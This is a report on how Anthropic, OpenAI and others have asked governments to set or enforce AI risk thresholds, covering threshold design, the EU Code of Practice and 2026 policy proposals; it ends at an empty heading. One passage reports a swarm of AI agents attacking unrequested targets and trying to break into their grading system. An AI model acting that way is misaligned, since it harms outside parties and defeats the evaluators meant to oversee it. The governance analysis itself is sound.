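# Frontier AI developers' public calls for governments to set risk thresholds

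## What a risk threshold is and who sets it today

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Before a large training run or a release, they have to decide, largely by their own standards, whether the danger to the public is small enough to go ahead. Several of them have said publicly that governments should set the limit instead. The best-known calls come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that includes all three companies, have also published views on thresholds. The meaning of any such call depends on which kind of threshold the company has in mind and how much of the work of setting it the company wants governments to do.

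### Four kinds of threshold

A risk threshold is a stated limit on risk, which combines how bad a harm is with how likely it is. An activity that would exceed the limit may not go ahead. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives a template in which the likelihood of cybercriminals using an AI system to cause a certain amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a certain number of percentage points. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives a numerical example of no more than a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

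A capability threshold is a level of model ability that triggers extra safeguards. OpenAI has one for AI that speeds up AI research. A model crosses it if it makes a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, possible in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. The definition doesn't cover how much harm would follow or how likely that harm is. Ability is an imperfect proxy for risk, because the harm also depends on how many people want to misuse the model and how well society has prepared.

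A severity bar is a minimum size of harm, such as 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, with no probability attached. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) quotes two from company policies. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. xAI sets its bar at more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or from cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure. A company could accept a one-in-ten chance of such an event or insist on one in ten million, and either would be consistent with the bar.

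Finally, a compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) to train it. This threshold determines who is covered but doesn't set how much risk is allowed. It also goes out of date quickly. The experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter in the EU's Code of Practice, a guide to complying with the Act, assumed that its rules would cover 5 to 15 companies. In a statement at the start of the Future of Life Institute's online copy, *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warn that hundreds of models could pass the 10^25 mark within a few years.

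People in the field do not consistently distinguish risk thresholds from capability thresholds. OpenAI's 2023 safety policy called its capability thresholds "risk thresholds", as Koessler and colleagues point out. So a company can ask for government "thresholds" without asking anyone to say how much risk is too much.

### What a complete risk threshold has to state

Aviation has the clearest example of a risk threshold. Under guidance the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued in 1988, a failure that would prevent "continued safe flight and landing" may have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring per flight-hour. Campos and colleagues calculate that this is equivalent to one catastrophic event in about 114,000 years of continuous flying by a single aircraft.

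That rule specifies a harm (failures that stop a plane from flying on and landing safely), a probability (one in a billion) and a period (an hour of flight). It also limits what is counted to failure conditions, rather than every way a flight can end badly. The number alone does not specify how confident the manufacturer must be in its estimate. A complete risk threshold for AI would need all five elements: harm, probability, period, what is counted and required confidence.

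What a risk threshold means depends on the period and the range of accidents it covers. Koessler and colleagues suggest that twelve months would suit a company's business cycle, but developing a biological weapon may take several years, so a one-year window could miss the harm that worries people most. The range of accidents matters too. The FAA once had three separate limits of 30 in a million for rocket launches, covering explosive debris, toxic release and blast. It later replaced them with a single combined limit of one in 10,000. The total permitted risk hardly changed, although the new figure looks more than three times as lax.

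Deciding which harms to count is harder for AI than for aircraft. An AI threshold might cover harm anywhere in the world, because the companies sell their services globally. Whoever sets it must also decide which indirect harms count. It should probably include an attack that a criminal carries out with a model's help, but perhaps not the income a worker loses when displaced by AI. The threshold also needs a baseline. Cyberattacks happened before AI, so it makes sense to measure the increase that a model causes, but the comparison could be with a world without AI or with one in which every competitor has already released something similar. Koessler and colleagues warned in 2024 that if risk estimates included the models competitors were expected to release, each company might behave recklessly partly because it expected the others to. Some company policies now contain provisions of roughly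 this kind. Stelling and colleagues found clauses in OpenAI's policy, and in the version of Anthropic's that was current in 2025, that let the company judge its safeguards against competitors' practices. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's policy has a similar provision.

Whoever sets a threshold must also choose how to combine severity with probability. The simplest way, which Campos and colleagues prefer for the long run, is to multiply them, giving expected harm per unit of time. On that measure, a one-in-a-thousand chance of 1,000 deaths equals one certain death. Some regulators deliberately use a different rule. The Dutch nuclear limit for an accident that kills 10 × N people is a yearly probability of 10^-5 / N^2. That is one in 100,000 for ten deaths and one in ten million for a hundred, so an accident ten times as large has to be a hundred times as unlikely. People who worry mainly about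 a single enormous AI catastrophe would presumably want a rule like the Dutch one.

The required level of confidence matters most where risk estimates are poor. A regulator who worries more about missing a real danger than about blocking a harmless product will set a stricter threshold or add a margin of safety. British nuclear regulators handle a related difficulty with two thresholds, treating a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. In schemes of this type, an operator whose risk falls between the two thresholds has to keep reducing it until the cost of further reductions would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

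### Four jobs for a government

"Government should set the threshold" can mean at least four things.

- Define the level. A public body writes down how much risk is too much, as the FAA did.
- Ratify a company's level. The company proposes a risk threshold, and a government formally approves it or sends it back.
- Judge whether a model meets the level. A government body examines the evidence, or appoints an independent evaluator to do so. In the United States the obvious candidate is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models.
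- Enforce the level. A government fines the company, or uses blocking authority, meaning a legal power to stop a model from being trained, used or released.

A government can take on some of these tasks and leave the rest. California's SB 53, for example, lets the state fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own safety policy, so the state enforces rules it did not define. A government could also set an official number but have nobody qualified to check a model against it. Enforcement can vary in strictness, too. Koessler and colleagues describe a range of consequences for crossing a risk threshold: the company might only have to notify the regulator, the regulator might have a veto, or the company might need permission to proceed.

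### Who sets the level now

AI companies mostly set their own risk thresholds today. In May 2024, 16 of them, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a set of voluntary commitments at an international summit in Seoul. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived by AGORA, commits each company to set out the thresholds at which severe risks from its models would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, and to explain how it chose them. The companies should define these thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate".

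In the document's strongest promise, each company commits not to develop or deploy a model if it cannot keep the model's risks below the thresholds. But the company sets the thresholds, so it also decides when the promise applies. A closing note lets companies base thresholds on model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the setting in which people use the model, so a company could keep the promise without ever stating a probability.

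The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul* reports that 27 nations agreed for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds, including agreeing on when a model's capabilities could pose severe risks. The EU's Code of Practice, which followed in July 2025, went further than the Seoul promises in most respects, but not on who sets the thresholds.

Under Measure 4.1 of the Code's safety chapter, the signatories themselves "describe and justify" how they will determine whether a model's systemic risks are acceptable. For each risk, they define measurable tiers based on model capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. They may also use risk estimates to define the tiers, but they do not have to. Measure 3.4 requires signatories to estimate the probability and severity of harm, but they may use words instead of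 numbers, such as "unlikely" for the probability and "high" for the impact. Under Measure 4.2, a company may proceed only if it has found the risks acceptable by its own criteria, after adding a safety margin that it also chooses.

*Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) quotes an earlier draft in which signatories would, where possible, define their tiers "on a fixed and comparable scale across Signatories". Measure 4.1 of the final text has no such requirement, so two companies can both comply while accepting different levels of danger.

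Of the four jobs, the EU has left definition to the companies and taken a share of judging and enforcing. Signatories send their full safety policy to the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisory body for these models. Before each model goes on the market, they also send a report with a detailed justification of why its risks are acceptable. This gives officials something to dispute, particularly because the criteria have to be "appropriate". The AI Office does not ratify the policy, since the company confirms it first and then notifies the Office. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the start of the Commission's enforcement powers, which include demands for information, access to models and recalls. The Code is voluntary, and developers may show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *GPAI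 code of practice* lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as signatories.

### What the companies have written down

Companies write their own safety frameworks, the published policies on which dangers a developer tests for and what it does when it finds them. Stelling and colleagues, who work at SaferAI, an organisation that rates developers' risk management, published the most detailed assessment of these frameworks in December 2025. They scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One of two researchers first scored each criterion, and two others reviewed all 780 scores for consistency. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

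Every company scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, the assessment's term for the maximum risk a company will accept. Meta scored highest at 22%, followed by OpenAI at 16% and xAI at 13%. The other nine, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, scored below 10%. Companies often describe the harm but leave out its probability. Meta, for example, scored 75% for listing the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent. No company combined severity with probability, and none documented a process for arriving at its tolerance. Google DeepMind's framework ties its capability thresholds to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining "heightened" or "severe".

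There are reasons to treat the percentages with some caution. SaferAI staff wrote the benchmark that the study applies, and they call it aspirational. SaferAI also helped G42, one of the twelve companies, write its framework. The scores cover documents, not conduct, so a company with strict private rules but a vague public policy would score badly. The study scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, which the company replaced in February 2026. The finding about missing probabilities is more reliable than the scores, because anyone can check it by reading the frameworks.

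A company that sets its own threshold can also change it. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework had a capability threshold for models that substantially accelerate AI research, and gave doubling the 2020–2024 pace as an example. Version 3.0 removes that figure and uses "historical rates" as the comparison. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for changes of this kind, and note that without one, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company has learned something or lowered its standards.

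### The case for regulators, and for capability thresholds in the meantime

Koessler and colleagues, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, argue that regulators are the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds. Their main reason is that a company collects the revenue from a model while the public bears most of the risk, such as the model helping someone build a weapon, so the company has an incentive to accept too much risk. A limit fixed in advance also makes it harder for the company to decide, once a product is ready, that whatever risk it carries is tolerable.

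They add that technical skill does not qualify anyone to make the value judgements involved, such as how much to spend to save a life, what future generations are owed, and how cautious to be when nobody knows the odds. Across industries and countries, the yearly probability that regulators accept for an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion. This wide range suggests that experts cannot simply look up the right figure for AI. Campos and colleagues also conclude that regulators should set the threshold, through democratically legitimate processes. Until then, they argue, developers implicitly set a tolerance through the safeguards they choose to build, and most outsiders cannot tell what it is.

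Koessler and colleagues do not want a risk threshold alone to decide whether a model goes ahead, because nobody can yet estimate the risk reliably. Past incidents supply little data, the worst outcomes are rare, and researchers have a poor understanding of why AI systems fail. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which hold the intelligence on who might misuse them. Testing a model's abilities is much easier than estimating the deaths it might cause.

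So they recommend first setting an acceptable level of risk, then building a risk model, which maps the steps from a model's ability to an actual harm. The risk model is used to find the ability at which the risk would exceed the acceptable level without further safeguards. That ability becomes the capability threshold, and day-to-day decisions rest mainly on it. The risk threshold serves as the justification for the capability threshold, and takes on a more direct role if risk estimates improve.

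This compromise is workable, but someone still has to check the companies' estimates. A company that knows the limit has a reason to produce an estimate just under it, and the uncertainty makes that easy to do. Koessler and colleagues expect that regulators may have to make their own estimates. They also suggest splitting each estimate among separate assessors. For a biological attack, one would judge how much a model helps with the idea, another how much it helps with acquiring the material, and others how much it helps with producing larger quantities, formulating the agent and releasing it.

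## Anthropic's case for government limits

Between 2023 and 2025, Anthropic mainly asked governments to make AI companies disclose more about their safety work. In June 2026 it proposed letting a government agency block dangerous models. In November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, extended the idea to models still in training or used only internally. Over those three years the requests became much stronger, but only slightly more precise about how much risk is too much.

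### Transparency first, 2023 to 2025

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei bases Anthropic's early position on how little anyone knew at the time. In 2023 and 2024 Anthropic already thought that AI might one day help produce biological weapons that could threaten millions of people, or misbehave on its own in ways that could threaten humanity. But it did not know what form these dangers would take, how best to test for them or how to reduce them. A law written that early might have created pointless paperwork and missed the most important risks. Amodei also cites Friedrich Hayek's point that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions about complicated economic tradeoffs, and the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that the effects of a technology are hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily.

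Anthropic settled on transparency requirements, under which developers would have to disclose their safety procedures and test results and report serious incidents. Legislators could later use that evidence to write narrow rules against the worst risks. In 2025 the company supported bills of this kind in California and New York.

The Collingridge dilemma also counts against this approach, because anyone who waits for clear evidence is likely to act late. Amodei partly accepts this objection, writing that the transparency measures were "not enough" but felt like all that was possible. He also worries that policymakers' recent steps are at least a year behind the technology.

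Amodei wrote this account afterwards, and it may make a series of positions look more planned than they were, but it fits evidence from the time. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reported in 2025 that he wanted a national transparency standard and opposed a Senate draft that would have barred states from passing AI laws for ten years. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026) describes a clause in the October 2024 version of the company's safety framework under which Anthropic would ask for more than transparency. If another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards. It would then invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate the risk down to an acceptable level.

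### The Responsible Scaling Policy and its 2026 rewrite

That safety framework is the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic first published in September 2023. It began as a set of if-then commitments. If a model reached a capability threshold, the company needed stricter safeguards before going further with it. Anthropic described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without measures that would keep risks "below acceptable levels". Many readers concluded that Anthropic would pause if it could not meet these conditions.

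The thresholds also had a political purpose. Anthropic (2026) explained when it announced version 3.0 of the policy that it had hoped reaching a threshold would produce evidence it could use to press other companies and governments to act. It also expected that some of the later safeguards, such as preventing misuse by state-level attackers, would probably be beyond what any single company could do.

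Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026, and Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. The first was that its capability thresholds had turned out to be much more ambiguous than expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing those tests does not show that the risk is high, and laboratory trials take so long that more powerful models are available before the results come in. Anthropic had a similar problem with the automation of research. In its running list of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for doing an entry-level researcher's job, but added that ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like.

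The second reason was that governments had moved slowly and had come to put competitiveness and growth first, with little progress on safety at the federal level. The third was that a company might be unable to implement the strictest safeguards alone. Anthropic cites a report by RAND, a research organisation, on protecting models from theft. RAND describes its highest security standard, meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable hacking institutions, as "currently not possible".

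All three reasons support an argument about collective action, which Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) sets out in full. It argues that the total risk depends on what every developer does. If one company stopped to build safeguards while the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the company that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Earlier versions of the policy aimed to keep the risk from Anthropic's own models acceptable whatever other developers did. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

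The policy sets this out in a table of four capability thresholds: helping people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, replacing the rare experts needed to design new ones, being in a position to sabotage high-stakes work, and automating research. At the threshold for new weapons, Anthropic plans to extend protections at least as strong as its current ones to more kinds of use, and to send policymakers recommendations about the most worrying threats. The policy's recommendation for the industry is much more demanding. It says developers should make a "strong argument" that attackers will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe on the scale of COVID-19 or worse, which would probably require security that could withstand well-resourced attackers. The difference between Anthropic's own plans and its recommendations for the industry is roughly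 what it thinks regulation, or some other form of coordination, has to provide.

The policy's four thresholds are capability thresholds, although it sometimes calls them "risk thresholds". Its recommended limit on risk is the phrase "significantly more likely", with no number attached. By contrast, Anthropic defines some of the capabilities in great detail. It would treat research as automated if AI could replace its entire research staff at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI had plausibly doubled the pace of progress. Anthropic has had to revise even this definition twice. In April 2026, it made clear that it meant the pace of progress and not the productivity of researchers. In July, it settled how the definition applies if AI is contributing a great deal but overall progress isn't speeding up.

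That experience is a good reason to doubt that a government could write a precise capability threshold without having to revise it later. It is less relevant to a risk threshold, because better tests of models would not determine how much risk the public should accept.

Anthropic writes that it would probably be best for third parties to govern all relevant frontier developers and decide which of them must argue that their systems are safe, and which of those arguments are adequate. National regulation could do this, and Anthropic would want countries to harmonise their standards of evidence. Until then, auditors and standards bodies could do it through voluntary schemes.

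For now, Anthropic's chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether to proceed. If they rely heavily on the argument that competitors' models pose similar risks, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve. Anthropic has promised to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong safety argument or no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, it will wait until it matches them.

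Williams and Freund, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI, were at first "rather negative" about the rewrite, mainly because Anthropic had dropped the implied promise to pause. They came to a more positive view, partly because the old promise had always had an escape clause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, makes the same point in *responsible scaling policy v3* (2026) and concedes that it had been easy to think the company was binding itself. But Williams and Freund also argue that Anthropic had not fully acted on its own logic. If the core problem is collective action and existing rules are insufficient, they reason, the company should campaign harder for strong regulation. Anthropic published a much stronger proposal about three months later.

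### The Advanced AI Framework

Amodei justifies the change in June 2026 by arguing that the risks are no longer hypothetical. His main example is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that showed how much damage AI-assisted hacking could do to banks, infrastructure and national security. He expects biological risks to follow soon, and serious risks from autonomous AI perhaps not long after. He therefore compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, and proposes regulation modelled on agencies like the FAA. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he wanted President Trump's executive order on AI to go further and make testing mandatory.

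In its Advanced AI Framework, published with the essay, Anthropic (2026) turned this into a list of legal obligations, written mainly for the US federal government. The obligations would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The compute threshold is the same as the EU's, but the financial test would exempt many of the smaller companies likely to cross that threshold in the next few years. It would also exempt a small company that found a cheap way to train a dangerous model. Anthropic recognises that dangerous models may come to need less computation, and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities might make sense later. An agency would review the criteria at least once a year.

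The obligations concentrate on four risk areas:

- biological weapons
- offensive cyber operations
- loss of control of AI systems
- automated research that could speed up any of the other three.

Developers would test for all four and publish summaries of the results, along with a safety framework and a report on each major new model. Every six months, they would also publish a risk report estimating how much risk remains after safeguards. They would have 15 days to tell the government about a critical safety incident, such as the theft of a model. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a company post with the same title as Amodei's essay, California and New York law already require testing, safety frameworks and model reports. The proposal adds the regular risk reports and the independent evaluators.

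Within six months of the law's enactment, each developer would have to engage at least one independent evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The evaluator would get the unredacted risk report, access to the most capable models and reasonable answers to its questions. It would then publish a review, including whether it disagreed with the developer about the overall level of risk. Anthropic acknowledges that companies might pick the most lenient evaluator, and suggests that agencies could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases. A government agency could eventually supplement or replace the private evaluators.

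Anthropic is least definite about the power to block a model. It writes that there should ultimately be a way to "block or deter" the deployment of models that pose significant catastrophic risks, and then offers a menu of options. An agency could act in four situations:

- The developer has not completed or published the required documents or evaluation.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
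- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer's risk assessment or the independent evaluation found that its models, as deployed, pose a "significant risk of catastrophic harm" even with safeguards.

The agency could then seek fines, a ban on deploying further models until the developer fixes the problem, or, in extreme cases, restrictions on models already in use. Anthropic also lists possible protections against abuse of these powers. Legislators could require the agency to seek any remedy in court, with a fast track for emergencies. They could require it to treat equally capable models alike, with quick judicial review, or forbid it to act on its own assessment of risk.

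### What level is unacceptable, and who decides

In his essay, Amodei proposes letting the government block models that present "unacceptable risks". The framework's corresponding phrase is "significant risk of catastrophic harm", and neither text gives a probability.

The framework supplies two of the five elements of a complete risk threshold. It specifies the severity of harm by citing California's SB 53, which covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It also partly specifies what to count, since the risk must fall in one of the four areas, remain after safeguards and come from models as deployed. It gives no period or required level of confidence, and its only indication of probability is the word "significant". If a developer and its evaluator agreed that a model had a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of causing such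 an incident, they could not determine from the framework whether the agency could block the model.

Anthropic's aviation comparison therefore covers only part of what the aviation regulator does. It includes the mandatory inspections and the power to ground an aircraft, but not the written numerical limit.

The trigger for blocking a model on grounds of risk is a finding by the developer or the evaluator. A developer would rarely publish a finding that its own deployed models were dangerous, so in practice the decision would usually rest with the evaluator. The agency would check that the evaluator was competent and had enough access, then act on its conclusion. If legislators also chose the option that forbids the agency to use its own assessment, officials who thought the evaluator had been too lenient could do nothing about it as long as the evaluation met the procedural requirements.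 Officials would have more influence if the government took over the evaluator's role, or if the agency used its rulemaking power to define "significant". Anthropic raises the first possibility but not the second.

Anthropic's reason for restricting the agency is reasonable. Amodei wants protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, and a power to block a company's main product would be easy to abuse. But a published limit is one of the usual protections against arbitrary decisions, because a company can go to court if officials depart from it. The word "significant" is much harder for a judge to apply. Anthropic could reply that nobody can estimate these probabilities well enough for a number to help. Koessler and colleagues share that doubt but still want someone to set the acceptable level of risk first, a step the June framework skips. Courts would also have to be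 able to apply terms like these in any law such as the draft federal bill Anthropic circulated in 2026.

### From blocking models to pacing them

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) shifted the focus from the danger of particular models to the speed of the whole industry. Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside targets that nobody had asked them to attack, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and had tried to break into the system that was grading them. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds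 of billions of dollars in damage, but he again gave no probability.

Amodei's plan has three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to do this immediately and wanted governments to require it of its competitors. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. When Amodei summarised the plan two months later, he gave governments a larger part in the second step, describing it as governments and industry working together to govern the pace of AI.

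*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, outlines legislation built on five principles: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. Amodei still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable.

Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes the most important passages of Amodei's proposal. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or third parties they license, would carry out mandatory testing. The government could block releases, as well as internal training and deployment, that present "an unacceptable risk to the public". A well-defined administrative process would guard against "arbitrary, secretive" decisions. In the passage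 on unacceptable risk, Amodei does not attach a probability to "unacceptable" or say who would define it.

The speed limit would be a waiting period before a company could use a much more capable model to improve future ones. Citing Reuters, Michael Parekh (2026) reports in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* that the proposed period is 60 to 90 days, much longer than the one Anthropic has adopted for itself. The request is unusually concrete, but it doesn't settle how dangerous a model is allowed to be once the wait is over.

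The fifth principle comes closer to a threshold. In September Amodei had floated slowing frontier development by either capping the computation that companies use to make models more capable or blocking models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security. Parekh reports in a second instalment that Amodei now prefers the capability thresholds, with a qualified agency in charge, because they reward companies for making models safer. Parekh thinks this principle and the power to block training together amount to "something close to a license to train". That describes the powers fairly, but the conditions for getting such a licence are still missing.

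Part 2 also takes a firmer line on state law. In June Anthropic was willing to accept narrow preemption if Congress passed a federal regime at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures. Amodei now wants any federal bill to be primarily "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He adds that complying with the legislation should not shield companies from lawsuits. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026), who is critical of Anthropic's broader strategy, strongly agrees with him on both points.

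### Risky use inside companies

The objection that the June framework neglected the risks of models that companies use internally is partly right. The framework counts internal use as a source of catastrophic risk, and its six-monthly risk reports would cover internal models that are substantially riskier than the public ones. But a developer would have to report on an individual model only when it made the model generally available. None of the agency's remedies would stop a training run. They concern "deployment", which could include deployment to a company's own staff, though this is unclear.

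The omission matters because Anthropic, in its own scaling policy, expects the risk of sabotage by AI to arise first inside major AI companies. There, models can influence how their successors are trained and what evidence people use to judge their safety. Automated research, one of the framework's four risk areas, also happens largely inside AI companies. A company could use a dangerous model for its own research for months before releasing anything that required a model report.

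Part 2 answers most of this objection. The risk assessment would come at the start of training or internal use, evaluators inside the company could watch what it did with unreleased models, and the blocking power would explicitly cover internal training and deployment. The speed limit targets the internal use that worries Amodei most. Timing is still a problem, because there is no finished model to test at the start of a training run. An agency that wanted to block the run would have to rely on forecasts of the model's abilities, which are presumably even less certain than the tests Anthropic already finds ambiguous. Part 2 is also an outline of principles, and it would take detailed legislation to show how the blocking power would work in practice.

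### Which jobs Anthropic asked government to do

Anthropic asks most clearly for enforcement. The June framework includes fines that rise with a company's global revenue and several ways to restrict deployment, and Part 2 adds the power to stop training. Anthropic also asks government to help judge whether models are safe enough, but would share that work with private evaluators. In June, the agency would mostly have supervised those evaluators. By November, Amodei wanted agencies or their licensees to do the testing and the government to make the decision at the end.

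Anthropic has not asked governments to ratify risk thresholds proposed by companies. Under the June framework, a developer would write its own safety policy and certify each year that it had followed it, and no official would have to approve the level of risk it accepted. The closest Anthropic comes is the scaling policy's recommendation that third parties rule on companies' safety arguments, but those third parties would be approving an argument about a particular set of models rather than a risk threshold that a company had proposed.

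The agency-run capability thresholds in Part 2 go further toward defining an acceptable level of risk than anything Anthropic had proposed before. To set them, the agency would have to decide what probability of catastrophe it would accept, but Anthropic has not asked it to put that figure in writing.

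## OpenAI's case for democratic control of AI risk

In 2023, OpenAI's leaders wanted a public authority that could license frontier developers and restrict what they released, close to what Anthropic asked for three years later. In June 2026, eight days before Anthropic published its framework, OpenAI proposed mandatory government testing but ruled out any power to stop a release. Over the same period, OpenAI became more emphatic that democratic governments should be in charge.

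### Licences and inspectors in 2023

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified to a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023. He proposed an agency that would license any AI project above a certain level of capability and could withdraw the licence if the developer broke safety standards. The standards would focus on dangerous abilities, such as whether a model could copy itself and escape onto the internet, and independent auditors would check compliance. Altman described capability thresholds but did not say what probability of catastrophe the agency should consider unacceptable.

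Six days later, Altman and two co-founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, proposed a similar body for the whole world in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). It would be modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. For any project above a threshold of capability or computing resources, the body could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. Developers below the threshold would need no licence or audit. The three co-founders thought that tracking computing power and energy use might make the scheme practical, and that companies could start by voluntarily following some of the rules such an agency might later impose. They also suggested that the leading developers could agree, with the new organisation's backing, to limit how much frontier capability grows each year.

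The democratic part of the proposal was vaguer. Altman and his co-founders wanted people worldwide to decide the "bounds and defaults" of AI democratically, but they had not yet worked out how. They seem to have been thinking mainly of limits on how AI behaves with its users, because they added that users should have a lot of control within those bounds. They called for strong public oversight of deployment decisions, but did not say who would decide how much catastrophic risk was acceptable or who would write the safety standards.

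OpenAI's *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023), filed with a US government agency that June, also has a section on registration and licensing for highly capable models.

### The June 2026 blueprint

In its blueprint for federal law, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI writes that "democratic governments—not private companies acting alone—must ultimately determine the rules". It adds that no single lab, company or interest group should decide how fast AI advances.

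The proposed law would build on state measures in California, New York and Illinois, and then displace state laws on the same risks. Developers would have to test their models for dangers such as cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and progress towards recursive self-improvement. They would have to add safeguards and explain why any remaining risks are "appropriately managed". They would also have to publish safety frameworks, hire an outside auditor every year and report critical safety incidents. Companies that failed to comply would face enforceable penalties.

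Congress would also make CAISI a permanent institution with its own funding. Once CAISI had enough experts and capacity, it would have to evaluate the abilities, safeguards and remaining risk of the most capable models before their public release. It could recommend changes but could not approve or block a release. The developer would decide whether to release the model, then publish CAISI's findings and its own response. If CAISI missed the legal deadline, for example because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

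OpenAI could reconcile this arrangement with its opening principle by treating Congress as the democratic decision-maker and CAISI as its adviser. The blueprint supports that reading, since CAISI's mission would be to give policymakers the information they need to judge whether safeguards are adequate and how fast AI should develop. If CAISI found something alarming, Congress could pass another law, but that would take months at best, and the developer could release the model in the meantime.

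The law that OpenAI outlines also contains no risk limit for Congress to vote on. The developer would decide, at least initially, whether its remaining risks were "appropriately managed". The auditor would check whether the developer had followed the rules, including its own safety framework, but would not necessarily assess whether that framework accepted too much risk. A developer could therefore pass the audit while accepting a level of risk that most voters would reject.

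### OpenAI's reasons for withholding a veto

OpenAI's main reason is that building a new institution is hard. It wants policymakers to first build CAISI's expertise and credibility, and to add responsibilities only as the staff, money and legal authority become available. It also wants to protect what it calls iterative deployment, in which a company releases successive versions of a model and learns from their use. A slow evaluator would discourage that. Finally, OpenAI argues that good evaluation needs several sources of expertise "rather than a single institutional gatekeeper".

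The capacity argument is a good reason not to give CAISI a veto immediately, but a weaker reason never to give it one. Under the blueprint, mandatory evaluations would begin only once CAISI was competent to carry them out, so much of the reason for the restriction on blocking would be gone by the time it mattered. OpenAI says CAISI should be able to take on new responsibilities as risks become clearer, but it doesn't list blocking authority among them or describe what would justify adding it.

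The gatekeeper argument conflates supplying evidence with making the decision. A regulator can take evidence from many laboratories and outside experts and still make the final decision.

CAISI's findings could matter even without a veto. OpenAI wants companies to remain liable for severe harms, with no blanket legal protection. If a developer released a model against CAISI's published advice and people died, the advice would presumably be strong evidence in court. OpenAI also wants federal agencies to stop using frontier systems that have not had a recognised safety evaluation, so any developer that avoided testing would lose a valuable customer. But this rule would only require that an evaluation had taken place, so an agency could still buy a model that had done badly.

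### A provision-by-provision critique

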